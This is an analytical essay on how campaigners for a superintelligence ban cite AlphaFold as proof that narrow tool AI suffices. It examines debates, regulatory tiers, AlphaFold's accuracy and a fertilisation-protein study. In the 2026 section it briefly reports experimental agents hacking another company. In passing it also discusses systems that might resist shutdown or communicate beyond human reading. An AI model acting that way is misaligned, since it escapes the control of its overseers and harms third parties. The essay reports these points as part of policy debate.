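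Williams wrote that medical breakthroughs, scientific discovery and personalised education do not require "an uncontrollable superintelligence". The word "uncontrollable" makes her claim much easier to defend, because hardly anyone believes that medicine needs a superintelligence nobody can control. Supporters of superintelligence expect or hope to control it, and they think it would then achieve far more than tools. AlphaFold is only a partial answer to them, because it shows that at least one major problem didn't require superintelligence.

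*Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), from The World, reproduces an interview Tegmark gave in the week of the launch. He said superintelligence was threatening because a smarter species would probably end up in charge, and he wondered why anyone would build one. He said most people wanted AI tools they could control, mentioning tools for curing cancer and eliminating traffic accidents. Both are goals that no existing tool has achieved, and both are easier to explain to a radio audience than protein structure.

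The press release also reported a national poll in which only 5 percent of Americans supported the current state of unregulated development, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 64 percent thought that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Tegmark summed this up as 95 percent of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence, and his Web Summit talk on "the 95% AI" took its name from a similar claim. The 95 percent seems to be everyone outside the 5 percent, so it could include people with no opinion and people who would accept superintelligence with a few rules. The 64 percent is a better measure of support for the Statement, though neither figure shows how much benefit people expect from tools alone.

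### Tegmark's debate with Dean Ball

Tegmark brought up AlphaFold while defending the Statement against Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the podcaster Liron Shapira asked both men whether governments should ban superintelligence until the Statement's two conditions were met.

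Ball first objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would cover things people want. He described a system that had largely solved mathematics, made a century of progress in some sciences within a decade, and outperformed every human lawyer and programmer. It would also speed up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous.

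Tegmark replied that lawmakers need not define superintelligence. A company with a powerful system would have to convince independent experts that it would not cause certain harms, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. He compared this to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he had modelled it on the rules for other technology. He later said he had left the Statement vague on purpose. He argued that laws against child pornography came about because people first agreed they wanted them, and experts settled the definitions afterwards.

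That left the question of which AI systems would need approval. Tegmark argued that societies can learn from accidents with most technologies, as they did when they introduced seat belts and speed limits after cars, but that a single mistake with hydrogen bombs or superintelligence is too many. He said most of the benefits of AI were not particularly risky, and his first example was "AlphaFold, an absolutely superhuman tool for folding proteins, great for drug discovery". His other example was self-driving cars, which he believed could soon save more than a million lives a year. For tools like these, he was content to let people sue if something went wrong.

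AlphaFold matters more to Tegmark's argument than to Aguirre's lists, because Tegmark uses it to support a rule. If a model can be superhuman and still safe enough to be left to ordinary liability, then capability alone is no reason to require approval before release. This seems right for AlphaFold, whose users get a set of coordinates and decide for themselves what to do with them.

The description of AlphaFold is less precise than the rule. "Folding proteins" is shorthand for predicting their folded shapes, and "great for drug discovery" fits AlphaFold 3, which can model drug molecules, better than AlphaFold 2. Tegmark gave no example of a drug or of a project that AlphaFold had shortened, and Ball didn't ask for one.

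Ball had already raised a case that was harder for Tegmark's rule to handle. He said that a language model trained on genetic sequences could already do something like automated gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a virus more dangerous, and he pointed to early work by the Arc Institute in California. Such a model is narrow, like AlphaFold, because it works only on biological sequences. If Tegmark's rule counted systems as safe because they were narrow, it would count this one as safe too.

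Ball did not want to license such models. He preferred controls on the physical steps that follow, such as biosafety rules for laboratories and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because software is very hard to contain. Tegmark welcomed the government's work on biosecurity but returned to hydrogen bombs and superintelligence without saying how he would treat a virus-design model. His own standards, which would require companies to show that a system wouldn't help make biological weapons, could easily cover one. Models would then be judged by the harm they can do, and AlphaFold would pass because it is fairly harmless, regardless of how narrow or broad it is. Aguirre reaches a similar result by proposing stricter rules for expert virology systems.

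Tegmark and Ball disagreed about the wide range of systems between AlphaFold and a machine that could take over the world, but never argued about AlphaFold itself. Tegmark described AI development as a fork in the road, with ever better tools on one branch and superintelligence on the other, and complained that people in Congress saw only a choice between more AI and less. Ball's imagined system is hard to place on either branch. It is general, superhuman at many sciences, and helps to build its successors, yet Ball thinks people could live with it. Under Tegmark's approach, its developer would have to make a convincing safety case, and Tegmark did not indicate whether the developer could.

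Tegmark also asked companies to demonstrate that even the great tools he wanted were controllable, which sounds stricter than suing them afterwards. AlphaFold's developer would have little trouble with either approach, but whether anyone built a general tool could depend on whether they needed approval beforehand or faced liability afterwards.

Ball also argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it was safe. A ban would therefore leave the work to one officially approved group, a monopoly he considered dangerous in itself. AlphaFold has no bearing on that objection, and it does not help answer his worry that a regulator set up to prevent a takeover would end up blocking useful models because they threatened jobs.

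Ball and Tegmark disagreed most about the size of the danger. Ball put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, without further regulation, below 1 percent, perhaps at 0.01 percent. Tegmark thought it more than 90 percent likely that people would lose control if companies could legally launch superintelligence with no safety standards. A prohibition would make sense on Tegmark's estimate even if AlphaFold had never existed, but on Ball's it would do more harm than good unless tools could deliver almost everything superintelligence could. The AlphaFold example should matter most to people between these positions, who take the risk seriously but want to know what they would be giving up.

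People can easily mistake silence about superintelligence for support for tool AI. Tegmark praised the Action Plan for never mentioning AGI or superintelligence, and took this as a sign of how much people could do with tools alone. Ball explained that, at least from his perspective, the plan omitted the terms because it was so hard to know that everyone meant the same thing by them.

### How the allies would treat scientific AI

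PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants a treaty to stop the development of superhuman AI, would ban only general systems more powerful than today's, until developers can make them provably safe and the public controls them democratically. According to its *FAQ*, "almost all currently existing AI would be legal" under this proposal, and so would most future models. The FAQ doesn't name AlphaFold, but the exemption plainly covers it. The plan would ban Ball's imagined scientific system long before anyone had to decide whether it was a superintelligence.

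ControlAI, a nonprofit led by Andrea Miotti, puts more weight on autonomy. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. AlphaFold is neither autonomous nor able to outcompete humanity, so it falls outside this definition. A highly capable system that only answered questions might fall outside it too, in which case ControlAI's ban would restrict general scientific assistants less than PauseAI's. ControlAI had also given congressional offices a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence while letting other AI development continue for defence and competitiveness.

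These are outright exemptions for narrow models. Aguirre, by contrast, would apply his computation caps to every model and could ask for a safety case even from a system strong in only one property. The difference hardly matters for AlphaFold, but it would affect a large scientific model near the cap. PauseAI would exempt that model if it were narrow, while Aguirre would stop it at 10^27 FLOP whatever it did.

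The allies also differ on how long people would have to rely on tool AI before getting something more powerful. *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI's staff wrote before the Statement, proposes a solution that lasts at least 20 years. Tegmark told Ball that the world would be much better off reaching superintelligence safely in 20 years than sprinting to it in three, with controllable tools in the meantime. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Aguirre had talked of waiting five or ten years for a cure for cancer.

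The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. On that view, people would use narrow tools while they wait. Miotti rejects slowing down, arguing that it does nothing about the threat of extinction. The longer a halt lasts, the more the case for it depends on what tools can do, so a permanent or very long ban would need AlphaFold and its successors to achieve much more than a delay of a few years would.

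Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a treaty against the race to superintelligence, discussed "protein folding and AlphaFold" on Jim Rutt's podcast. The show notes list the topic next to the limitations of current AI, well before the treaty, so it probably came up as evidence of what AI can do, not as an example of what the treaty would allow. Soares and Rutt later compared the treaty with a ban on enriching uranium, and Rutt tentatively thought the proposal was a mistake.

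### AlphaFold in other people's arguments

Outside the organised campaigns, people use AlphaFold more freely in their arguments. *AI Explainer*, an introductory page on a personal website, calls it a narrow AI that has "effectively solved protein folding for biologists" and led to many breakthroughs in biology and medicine. The page then turns to the companies racing to build general AI despite the risks. Its argument is close to the institute's, but it makes it more confidently and claims more for AlphaFold than Lupas's group did. One such page is weak evidence of anything except that the argument is easy to repeat.

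A commenter on *dath ilan is currently getting along pretty well without AGI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, was sceptical of current attempts to extend human life, because people can't tell whether a treatment works until they have aged. AI might predict a drug's effects without the wait. The commenter saw no need for AGI to do this and thought that a future system, "AlphaFold-7 or something of the likes", "probably helps a lot".

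The comment is a guess that extrapolates a long way from AlphaFold to a model that doesn't exist. AlphaFold could learn from structures that laboratories had already determined. A model of how drugs affect ageing would need records of what happened to people who took them, and the commenter started from the premise that such results take a lifetime to collect. Better structure prediction would still help chemists design the drugs, so "helps a lot" may be right even if no model can predict how the drugs affect ageing.

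Critics of the AI industry have noticed that companies also benefit from the AlphaFold example. In 2026 the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog, responded to Demis Hassabis's near certainty that AI will cure all diseases within our lifetimes. It described AlphaFold as the most influential public demonstration of AI's supposedly miraculous powers. It also said that AlphaFold's press coverage was largely responsible for a common excuse for AI, that it may harm the environment but is at least curing diseases.

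Hassabis can treat AlphaFold as an early example of what more powerful AI will do for medicine, while Tegmark treats it as evidence that we don't need more powerful AI. AlphaFold's success doesn't settle which of them is right. Tegmark describes AlphaFold more accurately, as a narrow model that takes no actions. But Google DeepMind built it while also working towards general AI, and a narrow model's success in one field doesn't show how well the same approach will work in the next.

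The table compares the wording in these sources and in the two earlier uses by the institute's leaders.

| Source | Date | Wording | Point that AlphaFold supports | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute podcast, Aguirre speaking | March 2025 | "narrow purpose things like AlphaGo and AlphaFold" | Useful narrow AI exists | Modest and well supported |
| Statement, Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" | None; no system named | Modest, without evidence |
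| Press release, Hardin | October 2025 | "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" | None; no system named | Broad promise, without an example |
| Tegmark in debate, Shapira | Late 2025 | "an absolutely superhuman tool for folding proteins, great for drug discovery" | Very capable AI can be safe enough for ordinary liability | Good for AlphaFold; weaker for other biology models |
| Tegmark's talk, Web Summit | November 2025 | "controllable tools with one or two powers" | Medicine and materials science don't need superintelligence | Sweeping claim from one scientific example; software wrote the summary |
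| *AI Explainer* | Undated | "effectively solved protein folding for biologists" | Society can benefit greatly from narrow AI | Sound in outline, overstated in detail |
| Comment on *dath ilan is currently getting along pretty well without AGI* | Undated | "AlphaFold-7 or something of the likes probably helps a lot" | Extending life may not require AGI | Speculation about a future model |
| AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project | 2026 | "most influential public-facing demonstration" | AlphaFold's reputation serves as a defence of AI in general | Plausible opinion about public attitudes |

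### The campaign in 2026

Leading campaigners made their clearest uses of AlphaFold in 2025. Events in 2026 gave them more alarming material. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its experimental agents had hacked into another company, Tegmark explained the incident on Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. He called the agent a "canary in the coal mine" and warned about systems that pursue goals of their own. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* followed, using the definition of superintelligence from the institute's petition. In it, Tegmark said people were very close to being outsmarted.

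Campaign material can leave out AI tools. One ready-made post in the Future of Life Institute's *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, a kit for sharing the petition, covers the race to superintelligence, its danger and the demand for a ban, but doesn't mention innovative tools. A short post has little room for two ideas, and an urgent warning spreads more easily than a promise of advances in protein research.

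Campaigners who discussed the benefits of AI often used cancer as their example. In April, the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, released the podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), with the physician Emilia Javorsky as guest. She disputes the promise made for superintelligence, whereas Tegmark points to what a narrow tool has already done.

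When Miotti listed in September what a ban would leave untouched, he wrote that AI in general is "vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness". This is a sensible way to address legislators. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced one in Parliament. But his wording broadens what the campaign offers to protect. AlphaFold may be an example of the science, but military AI raises quite different questions about control, which the success of a free database of protein structures does not answer.

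In 2026 the public could compare AlphaFold with newer claims about AI in science. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's general-purpose model Claude, believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that AI might soon contribute more to progress than the best humans in nearly every field, and that people could lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

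If the proof holds up, a general system will have helped with a problem at least as famous as protein structure. The Statement would not necessarily ban such a system, since Claude is far from outperforming everyone at nearly everything. Ansari's pause, like PauseAI's proposal, would stop Claude's more powerful successors. Supporters of a pause would then have to justify giving up general models that have scientific achievements of their own, and AlphaFold, as an example of what a narrow model can do, would help their case less than it did in 2025.

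## The argument step by step, and whether AlphaFold fits the category

Campaigners seldom spell out how AlphaFold supports a halt. They come closest in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a policy proposal published a month before Aguirre's essay. In a question-and-answer section, the institute says developers can reliably capture "almost all of the benefits" of AI without AGI by building tool AI for specific problems. It adds that tool AI has already helped people "fold proteins and develop new medicines", and the only system it names there is AlphaFold.

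Getting from that example to that answer takes five premises, with one conclusion partway through and another at the end.

1. AlphaFold does a scientific task better than any human.
2. It does so without generality or autonomy.

So superhuman science does not require an autonomous general agent. This is the existence claim.

3. Enough of the problems people care about are like this one.
4. People with such tools can supply the rest.
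5. A halt would leave the building of such tools possible.

So giving up autonomous general agents costs little.

### What one example can prove

One good example is enough to prove the existence claim, that a system can do superhuman science without being an autonomous general agent. If AlphaFold meets the first two premises, the claim holds, no matter how many narrow models fail in other fields.

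One success can't show that enough problems are like this one, especially when people chose the example because it succeeded. If researchers tried narrow models on a thousand important scientific problems, the campaigners could point to AlphaFold whether 900 of those models worked or only one. AlphaFold does show that narrow models can sometimes work, which is a reason to be somewhat more hopeful about the other problems.

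Aguirre also has an argument for this step that doesn't depend on AlphaFold. He writes that for "nearly any discrete well-defined task a person can do", developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to do the task better than a person. That covers many tasks, such as spotting tumours on scans. But curing a disease is not a discrete task with a score, even if parts of the work are. How many valuable problems break down into such parts depends on the state of each science, and AlphaFold's success in one science is a poor guide to the others.

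AlphaFold is some evidence that people can supply the rest, since biologists have put its predictions to good use, but only for one kind of prediction in one field. We can learn almost nothing from it about what developers could build under a halt, because DeepMind built it when there was no halt.

Even if all five premises are true, the argument also needs an estimate of what autonomous agents would have added, because "costs little" compares what people would achieve with tools to what agents would have achieved. An agent might have solved the same problem ten years sooner, or gone on to solve problems nobody had thought of. Aguirre accepts part of this when he concedes that cures would take longer. The institute's answer doesn't include that concession.

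The words "enough" and "little" also mean different things to different people. Someone who mainly wants better treatments for dementia needs narrow tools to work on the problems of dementia research, and success with weather forecasts or new materials would not make up for failure there.

### Whether AlphaFold is superhuman

The first premise depends on the task, and the fair test is whether AlphaFold is better than people at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. The institute's descriptions are too generous. It says that AlphaFold "solved the protein-folding problem", but AlphaFold doesn't show how a chain folds. The institute's introduction credits AI tools with "Nobel prize-winning breakthroughs in drug discovery", but the prize was not for drugs.

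Many people say AlphaFold is superhuman at its task. The institute calls it "more intelligent than any human at its (narrow) task". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, says it has an "intuitive understanding of proteins that far exceeds that of any human". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale of AI performance proposed by Morris and colleagues. The top level is for systems that outperform 100 percent of humans, and AlphaFold is there under narrow AI, next to the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish.

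The comparison with chess is a little misleading, because Stockfish beats grandmasters at a game they play themselves, while nobody predicts protein structures by thought alone. Outperforming every unaided human at that task is therefore easy. A pocket calculator outperforms them at long division, and an X-ray machine shows what no eye can see. If "superhuman" meant only this, scientific instruments would have established the existence claim long before AI, and the claim would be uninteresting.

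AlphaFold is a better example than a calculator because it beat experts who had worked on the problem for decades with the best programs they could write. In a 2023 talk, *How is AI impacting science?*, Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about how research works, called it the biggest success of AI in science so far. He pointed out that more than a hundred other groups took part in the 2020 contest, and that AlphaFold 2's typical error was about a third of the next best method's. AlphaFold was therefore "better than any expert using any other program" in 2020.

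Nielsen also describes a test of whether this kind of model merely remembers the structures it trained on. The developers of OpenFold, an open-source near copy of AlphaFold 2, removed 95 percent of the known classes of protein shape from the training data and trained the model from scratch. The retrained model still did about as well as the first AlphaFold, the best system in the world in 2018. So it had learned something that carried over to unfamiliar shapes, though it lost much of AlphaFold 2's advantage over the first version.

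### Against the laboratory

Biologists needed AlphaFold because laboratories determine structures slowly, so in practice the most important comparison is with laboratory results. AlphaFold is far faster, but it is less accurate than good X-ray crystallography. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) found this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, where they compared 102 predictions directly with experimental data.

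Crystallographers use their data to map where a protein's electrons are, then fit a model of the protein into the map. Terwilliger's team computed maps without using the models in the Protein Data Bank, so that the maps would not be biased towards those models. The team then measured how well each model matched its map, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect fit. AlphaFold's predictions averaged 0.56, and the Protein Data Bank's models averaged 0.86. Some predictions had the right parts in slightly wrong places because the overall shape was distorted. Correcting for this raised the predictions' average to 0.67, which closed only about a third of the gap.

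Two crystals of the same protein also differ a little, because the molecules pack together differently, so the team measured those differences too. The median difference in backbone position was 0.6 ångström between two crystals, against 1.0 between a prediction and the archive's model. The team also compared side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and do much of the protein's chemistry. In regions where AlphaFold was at least moderately confident, 20 percent of side chains differed from the archive's model, and 7 percent clearly contradicted the experimental data. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6 and 2 percent.

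AlphaFold's mistakes were just as common in the places that mattered most to the experimenters. The papers describing these proteins discussed 733 amino acids by name, and AlphaFold got 53 of them clearly wrong, again 7 percent.

AlphaFold's confidence score is a useful warning but doesn't catch everything:

| Confidence score (pLDDT) | Median error, in ångströms | Share of positions wrong by more than 2 ångströms |
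|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10 percent |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22 percent |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33 percent |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77 percent |

Two ångströms is longer than the bond between two carbon atoms, so even among the positions predicted with the highest confidence, one in ten is wrong by enough to mislead a chemist designing a drug to fit there.

AlphaFold does better against nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a laboratory method that studies proteins in solution, than against crystallography. Nielsen cites a 2022 comparison of 904 human proteins, which found that AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than the NMR structures. One of the study's authors had helped to pioneer NMR in structural biology, so he had no obvious reason to favor AlphaFold.

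Many human proteins contain disordered regions, stretches of the chain with no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 2's predictions for them usually have low confidence. Terwilliger and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 predicts only 36 percent of the amino acids in human proteins with very high confidence, compared with 73 percent in the bacterium *E. coli*. They suggest that many of the uncertain human regions are disordered, in which case experiments would often show no structure there either. A low score is then reasonable, though a biologist learns little from it about what the region does.

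Other proteins switch between shapes. AlphaFold 2 only partly accounts for this, and it doesn't account for small molecules bound to the protein or chemical changes that cells make to it. In one case Terwilliger's team examined, the prediction didn't fit the map, but the map was unclear in that region. The chain probably takes several shapes there, and AlphaFold may have predicted one of the rarer ones.

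AlphaFold 3 handles many of the small molecules but is more prone to inventing structure. It uses a method similar to the one behind AI image generators, and it can give a disordered region a neat shape that doesn't exist. WIRED, in an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, called such errors "structural hallucinations" and listed them among the challenges for AlphaFold's next five years. These errors are worse than a low score because the user may not notice them.

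Terwilliger and colleagues sensibly recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking the details by experiment. *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, a 2023 editorial by Read, Baker and other structural biologists, calls the new methods transformative but argues that the field still needs experiments. The predictions also make experiments easier. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which crystallographers interpreted their data with an AlphaFold prediction after every starting model from the Protein Data Bank had failed.

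The first premise is true if the task is to predict a single protein's structure without an experiment, but not if it is to establish the structure to the standard a laboratory can reach. The existence claim needs only the weaker version, about prediction. But that version leaves more for people to do, so the campaigners can't use it here and then assume elsewhere that AlphaFold has finished the job.

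### Whether AlphaFold is narrow and passive

AlphaFold meets the second premise much more easily. Aguirre's liability rules define a passive system as one with very little ability to take actions or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. AlphaFold returns coordinates and confidence scores. A programmer could build an agent that runs AlphaFold and acts on the results, but the ability to act would come from the rest of the agent.

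AlphaFold also has the fixed, limited scope that the same rules require of a narrow system. Biologists have used it for more than looking up structures, such as finding new places where other molecules can bind to a protein. These uses don't make it general, because the model does the same thing each time and the biologists do the new part, as they do with a microscope.

A narrow training task doesn't always produce a narrow system. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word, but Aguirre argues that doing this well takes so many different abilities that the result is surprisingly general. He therefore considers it misleading to call these models narrow, as some people do. AlphaFold's task, predicting atomic coordinates, takes only a grasp of how proteins fit together, and nothing in its training data would teach it to write an email or plan an experiment.

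AlphaFold is narrow partly because of its subject. A scientific model trained on millions of research papers might have an equally specific purpose and still pick up general abilities. The second premise is true of AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, but developers who wanted the same result in another science would have to check that their model had stayed narrow.

### One corner of the category

Even if both premises are granted, AlphaFold is only a small part of what the campaigners call tool AI. The Future of Life Institute's proposal defines tool AI as AI that people can control, with a level of assurance that matches its risk tier. The definition sets no upper limit on ability. At tier 3, which covers systems strong in all three properties, a developer would need a mathematical proof that people could control the system and that it would never resist being turned off. An AGI with such a proof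 would count as tool AI, though nobody knows how to produce the proof.

The institute gives AlphaFold a score of one, for intelligence, which puts it in tier 1. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early language model that was general but often inaccurate, is also in tier 1 with a score of one, though the two systems have almost nothing else in common. The institute puts OpenAI's later model o3 in tier 2 because it is general and can answer science questions at PhD level.

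Aguirre says that systems with two properties will need "major efforts to manage" and also "have wider application". Their wider application matters as much as their risk. One of his main examples of how people could still get huge value from AI is a system with two properties, a smart, general "oracle" that answers questions without acting. An oracle could help with most of the problems that AGI is supposed to solve, and tools like it would have to replace much of what people lost in a halt. AlphaFold has been easy to control, but that is weak evidence about how hard an oracle would be to control.

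Aguirre warns that calling a system a tool doesn't make it safe. He compares a chainsaw, which is dangerous in careless hands, with a pet tiger, which is dangerous by nature. AlphaFold is closer to a harmless tool, so a campaign that wants people to accept tools that are dangerous when misused needs other examples.

Even Tier 1 systems, which the institute's proposal treats most mildly, would need safety audits by the national authorities wherever people could use them, including attempts by testers to make the system misbehave. AlphaFold is free to use almost everywhere, so its developers might have faced dozens of audits. A month later, Aguirre's essay softened this by making the requirements depend on risk and use.

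### Hard cases

The three-property test works well for AlphaFold because AlphaFold is an easy case. The table below shows how many of the three properties AlphaFold and seven other systems are each strong in, under a literal reading of Aguirre's definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| Expert virology model that only answers questions | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
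| Self-driving car, worse than a good driver | Strong | Weak | Weak | 1 |
| Self-driving car, at least as good as a good driver | Strong | Weak | Strong | 2 |
| GPT-4 with access to AlphaFold | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| o3 with access to AlphaFold | Weak | Strong | Strong | 2 |
| AlphaProof | Unclear | Weak | Strong | 1 or 2 |
| AlphaEvolve | Unclear | Unclear | Strong | 1, 2 or 3 |

The virology model gets the same scores as AlphaFold. Aguirre's scheme bases scrutiny on general capability, but he would make an exception for the virology model because he thinks some especially risky uses should trigger more scrutiny. He adds that the former US executive order on AI did something similar for biological capabilities. This is a sensible repair, but it means that AlphaFold is safe mostly because a protein's shape gives little direct help to someone who wants to hurt people, not because AlphaFold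 is narrow and passive.

Self-driving cars are the campaigners' other favourite example. Aguirre lists them as strong in autonomy and weak in generality, and says they should stay under the significant regulation they already face, without the strict liability he wants for AGI. He doesn't rate their intelligence, but by his definition an excellent self-driving car is strong in both intelligence and autonomy, while a mediocre one is strong only in autonomy. The cars that Tegmark hopes will save lives have to drive better than people, so they belong in tier 2. That may be right for a machine that can kill pedestrians, but it puts the car in a different regulatory class from AlphaFold, even though Tegmark mentions them together as tools that need little more than ordinary liability.

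Suppose a language model can call AlphaFold whenever a user asks about a protein. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong in generality only, and AlphaFold as strong in intelligence only. The pair stays in tier 1, even though their strengths would add up to tier 2, because his definition requires a general model to match experts across a broad range of tasks and AlphaFold adds only one skill. If the developer kept adding tools for chemistry, genetics and medical imaging, the system would at some point match experts across a broad range, but nobody could say which tool had moved it into tier 2.

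Counting computation wouldn't help find that point, because adding AlphaFold 2's training to GPT-4's would raise the total by only about 0.015 percent. A language model could gain several superhuman scientific skills this way with hardly any change in its reported computation.

A stronger language model makes the case simpler, because o3 is already in tier 2 without any tools. The case would then depend on whether the developer also let it act. An agent built on o3 that chose proteins, ran AlphaFold, and ordered laboratory work would be strong in all three properties, even though AlphaFold itself would be unchanged.

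Aguirre would accept such combinations if people could follow and control them and no single component came close to AGI. The components might work faster if they communicated in ways people couldn't read, but he would give up that speed. He credits the idea to earlier designs, including the "Comprehensive AI Services" model of Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Aguirre admits that composite systems may take more engineering than one enormous network, and argues that computation caps would help by ruling out the enormous network.

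Two of Google DeepMind's own systems are even harder to classify because each contains a language model. AlphaProof, announced in 2024, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. It combines a language model with the learning method behind AlphaZero, and it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses the company's general-purpose Gemini models to write computer programs. Other software runs and scores the programs, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method of its kind, which dated from 1969.

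AlphaProof can reasonably be called narrow, since it only does formal mathematics. Its autonomy is less clear. It may search through a very large number of steps with no person involved, which sounds like Aguirre's "many-step tasks", but every step is a move in a proof, and the checking software rejects invalid ones. A regulator who counted that as strong autonomy would have to count a chess program as strongly autonomous too.

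AlphaEvolve could fall in tier 1, 2 or 3. It works on any problem where software can score the answers, and its developers have used it on mathematics, chip design and data-centre scheduling, so a strict regulator could call it general. It runs for many rounds unsupervised, which might make it autonomous, and at its best it does expert-level work. On that reading, it belongs in tier 3 with AGI, and its developer would need approval before training it. Yet it also fits Aguirre's description of a good composite system, because people choose the problem, write the scoring program and can read the programs that come out. A lenient regulator would say that it only writes code for other software to test, and would treat it much like AlphaFold.

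AlphaEvolve also depends on far more computation than AlphaFold. Aguirre estimates that training models such as Gemini takes about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which is thousands of times AlphaFold 2's total and between a hundredth and a tenth of his proposed cap. His plan would allow AlphaEvolve, but it would improve with Gemini only until Gemini reached the cap. PauseAI's proposal would stop the improvement sooner, because it would ban general systems more powerful than today's.

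Campaigners who talk about building more systems like AlphaFold could mean systems with the same design or systems with a similar purpose. AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof, from the same company, have a similar purpose, but their design depends on general models. If much future AI for science is built like AlphaEvolve, a halt that spared every narrow model could still hold it back.

### The reply that the category is not empty

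Campaigners have a good answer to much of this. The Future of Life Institute asked whether AGI is *necessary* for AI's benefits, and one clear case is enough to show that it isn't always. AlphaFold can be that case without resembling every other tool. Anyone who says that a particular benefit needs an autonomous general agent should then explain why.

This reply is right about narrow AI. It also answers the objection that AlphaFold is less accurate than laboratory experiments, since a tool doesn't have to be perfect to fit the category. It usefully shifts the burden of proof, because AI companies often speak as if curing diseases and building AGI were a single project.

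But AlphaFold shows only that narrow, passive AI can do valuable science. It is not evidence that anyone can build Aguirre's fuller version of tool AI, which adds general-purpose AI and guaranteed control. Coding assistants and research tools show that general-purpose AI is useful, but their developers can't yet guarantee what these systems will do. A strong general tool with that guarantee may not exist yet.

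The reply shows only that the category isn't empty. Most people who favour building AGI believe that it would bring far more benefits, much sooner, not that every benefit requires it. So the reply doesn't answer them, and it doesn't support the institute's claim that tools can capture almost all of the benefits.

Aguirre has an argument that doesn't need that claim. Even if AGI had some enormous benefit that tools couldn't provide, he says, people could wait until they knew how to build it safely and almost everyone would still get the benefit, whereas rushing could end in disaster. "Almost everyone" leaves out the people who would die waiting, and the argument works only if the danger is large and waiting would reduce it. But it lets a campaigner use AlphaFold for the existence claim alone, and defend a halt as worthwhile without promising that little would be lost.

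## Whether science can advance this way without autonomous agents

AlphaFold gives a biologist a protein's predicted shape, but turning that into a discovery takes further work. The campaigners' fourth premise is that people with such tools can do that work themselves. In AlphaFold's first years they had to, because no AI system could do it for them. By late 2026, AI companies had reported research in which agents did much of the work, which allows a comparison of the two approaches.

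### How a sperm joins an egg

Biologists found many of the proteins that sperm and eggs need by disabling genes in animals and checking whether fertilisation still worked. *The Sperm Protein Spaca6 is Essential for Fertilization in Zebrafish* summarises the results. In mammals, a sperm protein called IZUMO1 attaches to an egg protein called JUNO. Sperm without IZUMO1 can get through the egg's outer coat but can't fuse with the egg. The egg also needs a protein called CD9, and mouse sperm need at least six others, including SPACA6. Biologists then knew many of the proteins involved but not how they fit together, and such complexes can be too short-lived to detect easily in experiments.

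AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 that predicts how several proteins fit together, is well suited to this problem. *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse* describes how researchers first used AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins essential for fertilisation. They noticed that TMEM81, a protein whose gene is active in developing sperm, resembled both IZUMO1 and SPACA6. They added it to a set of proteins already known to be important, then used the program to predict which pairs would bind, without specifying any expected pairs. The results pointed to a complex of five proteins, three from the sperm (IZUMO1, SPACA6 and TMEM81) and two from the egg (JUNO and CD9).

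The researchers then confirmed that the parts of the complex could sit on the correct cell membranes. AlphaFold-Multimer doesn't model the sugar molecules that cells probably attach to these proteins, so the researchers also confirmed that the complex left room for them. They concluded only that the five proteins could form such a complex.

In a 2024 study in *Cell*, Deneke and colleagues ran an AlphaFold-Multimer screen that also pointed to a protein complex joining sperm and egg, and they went further by testing the prediction in animals.

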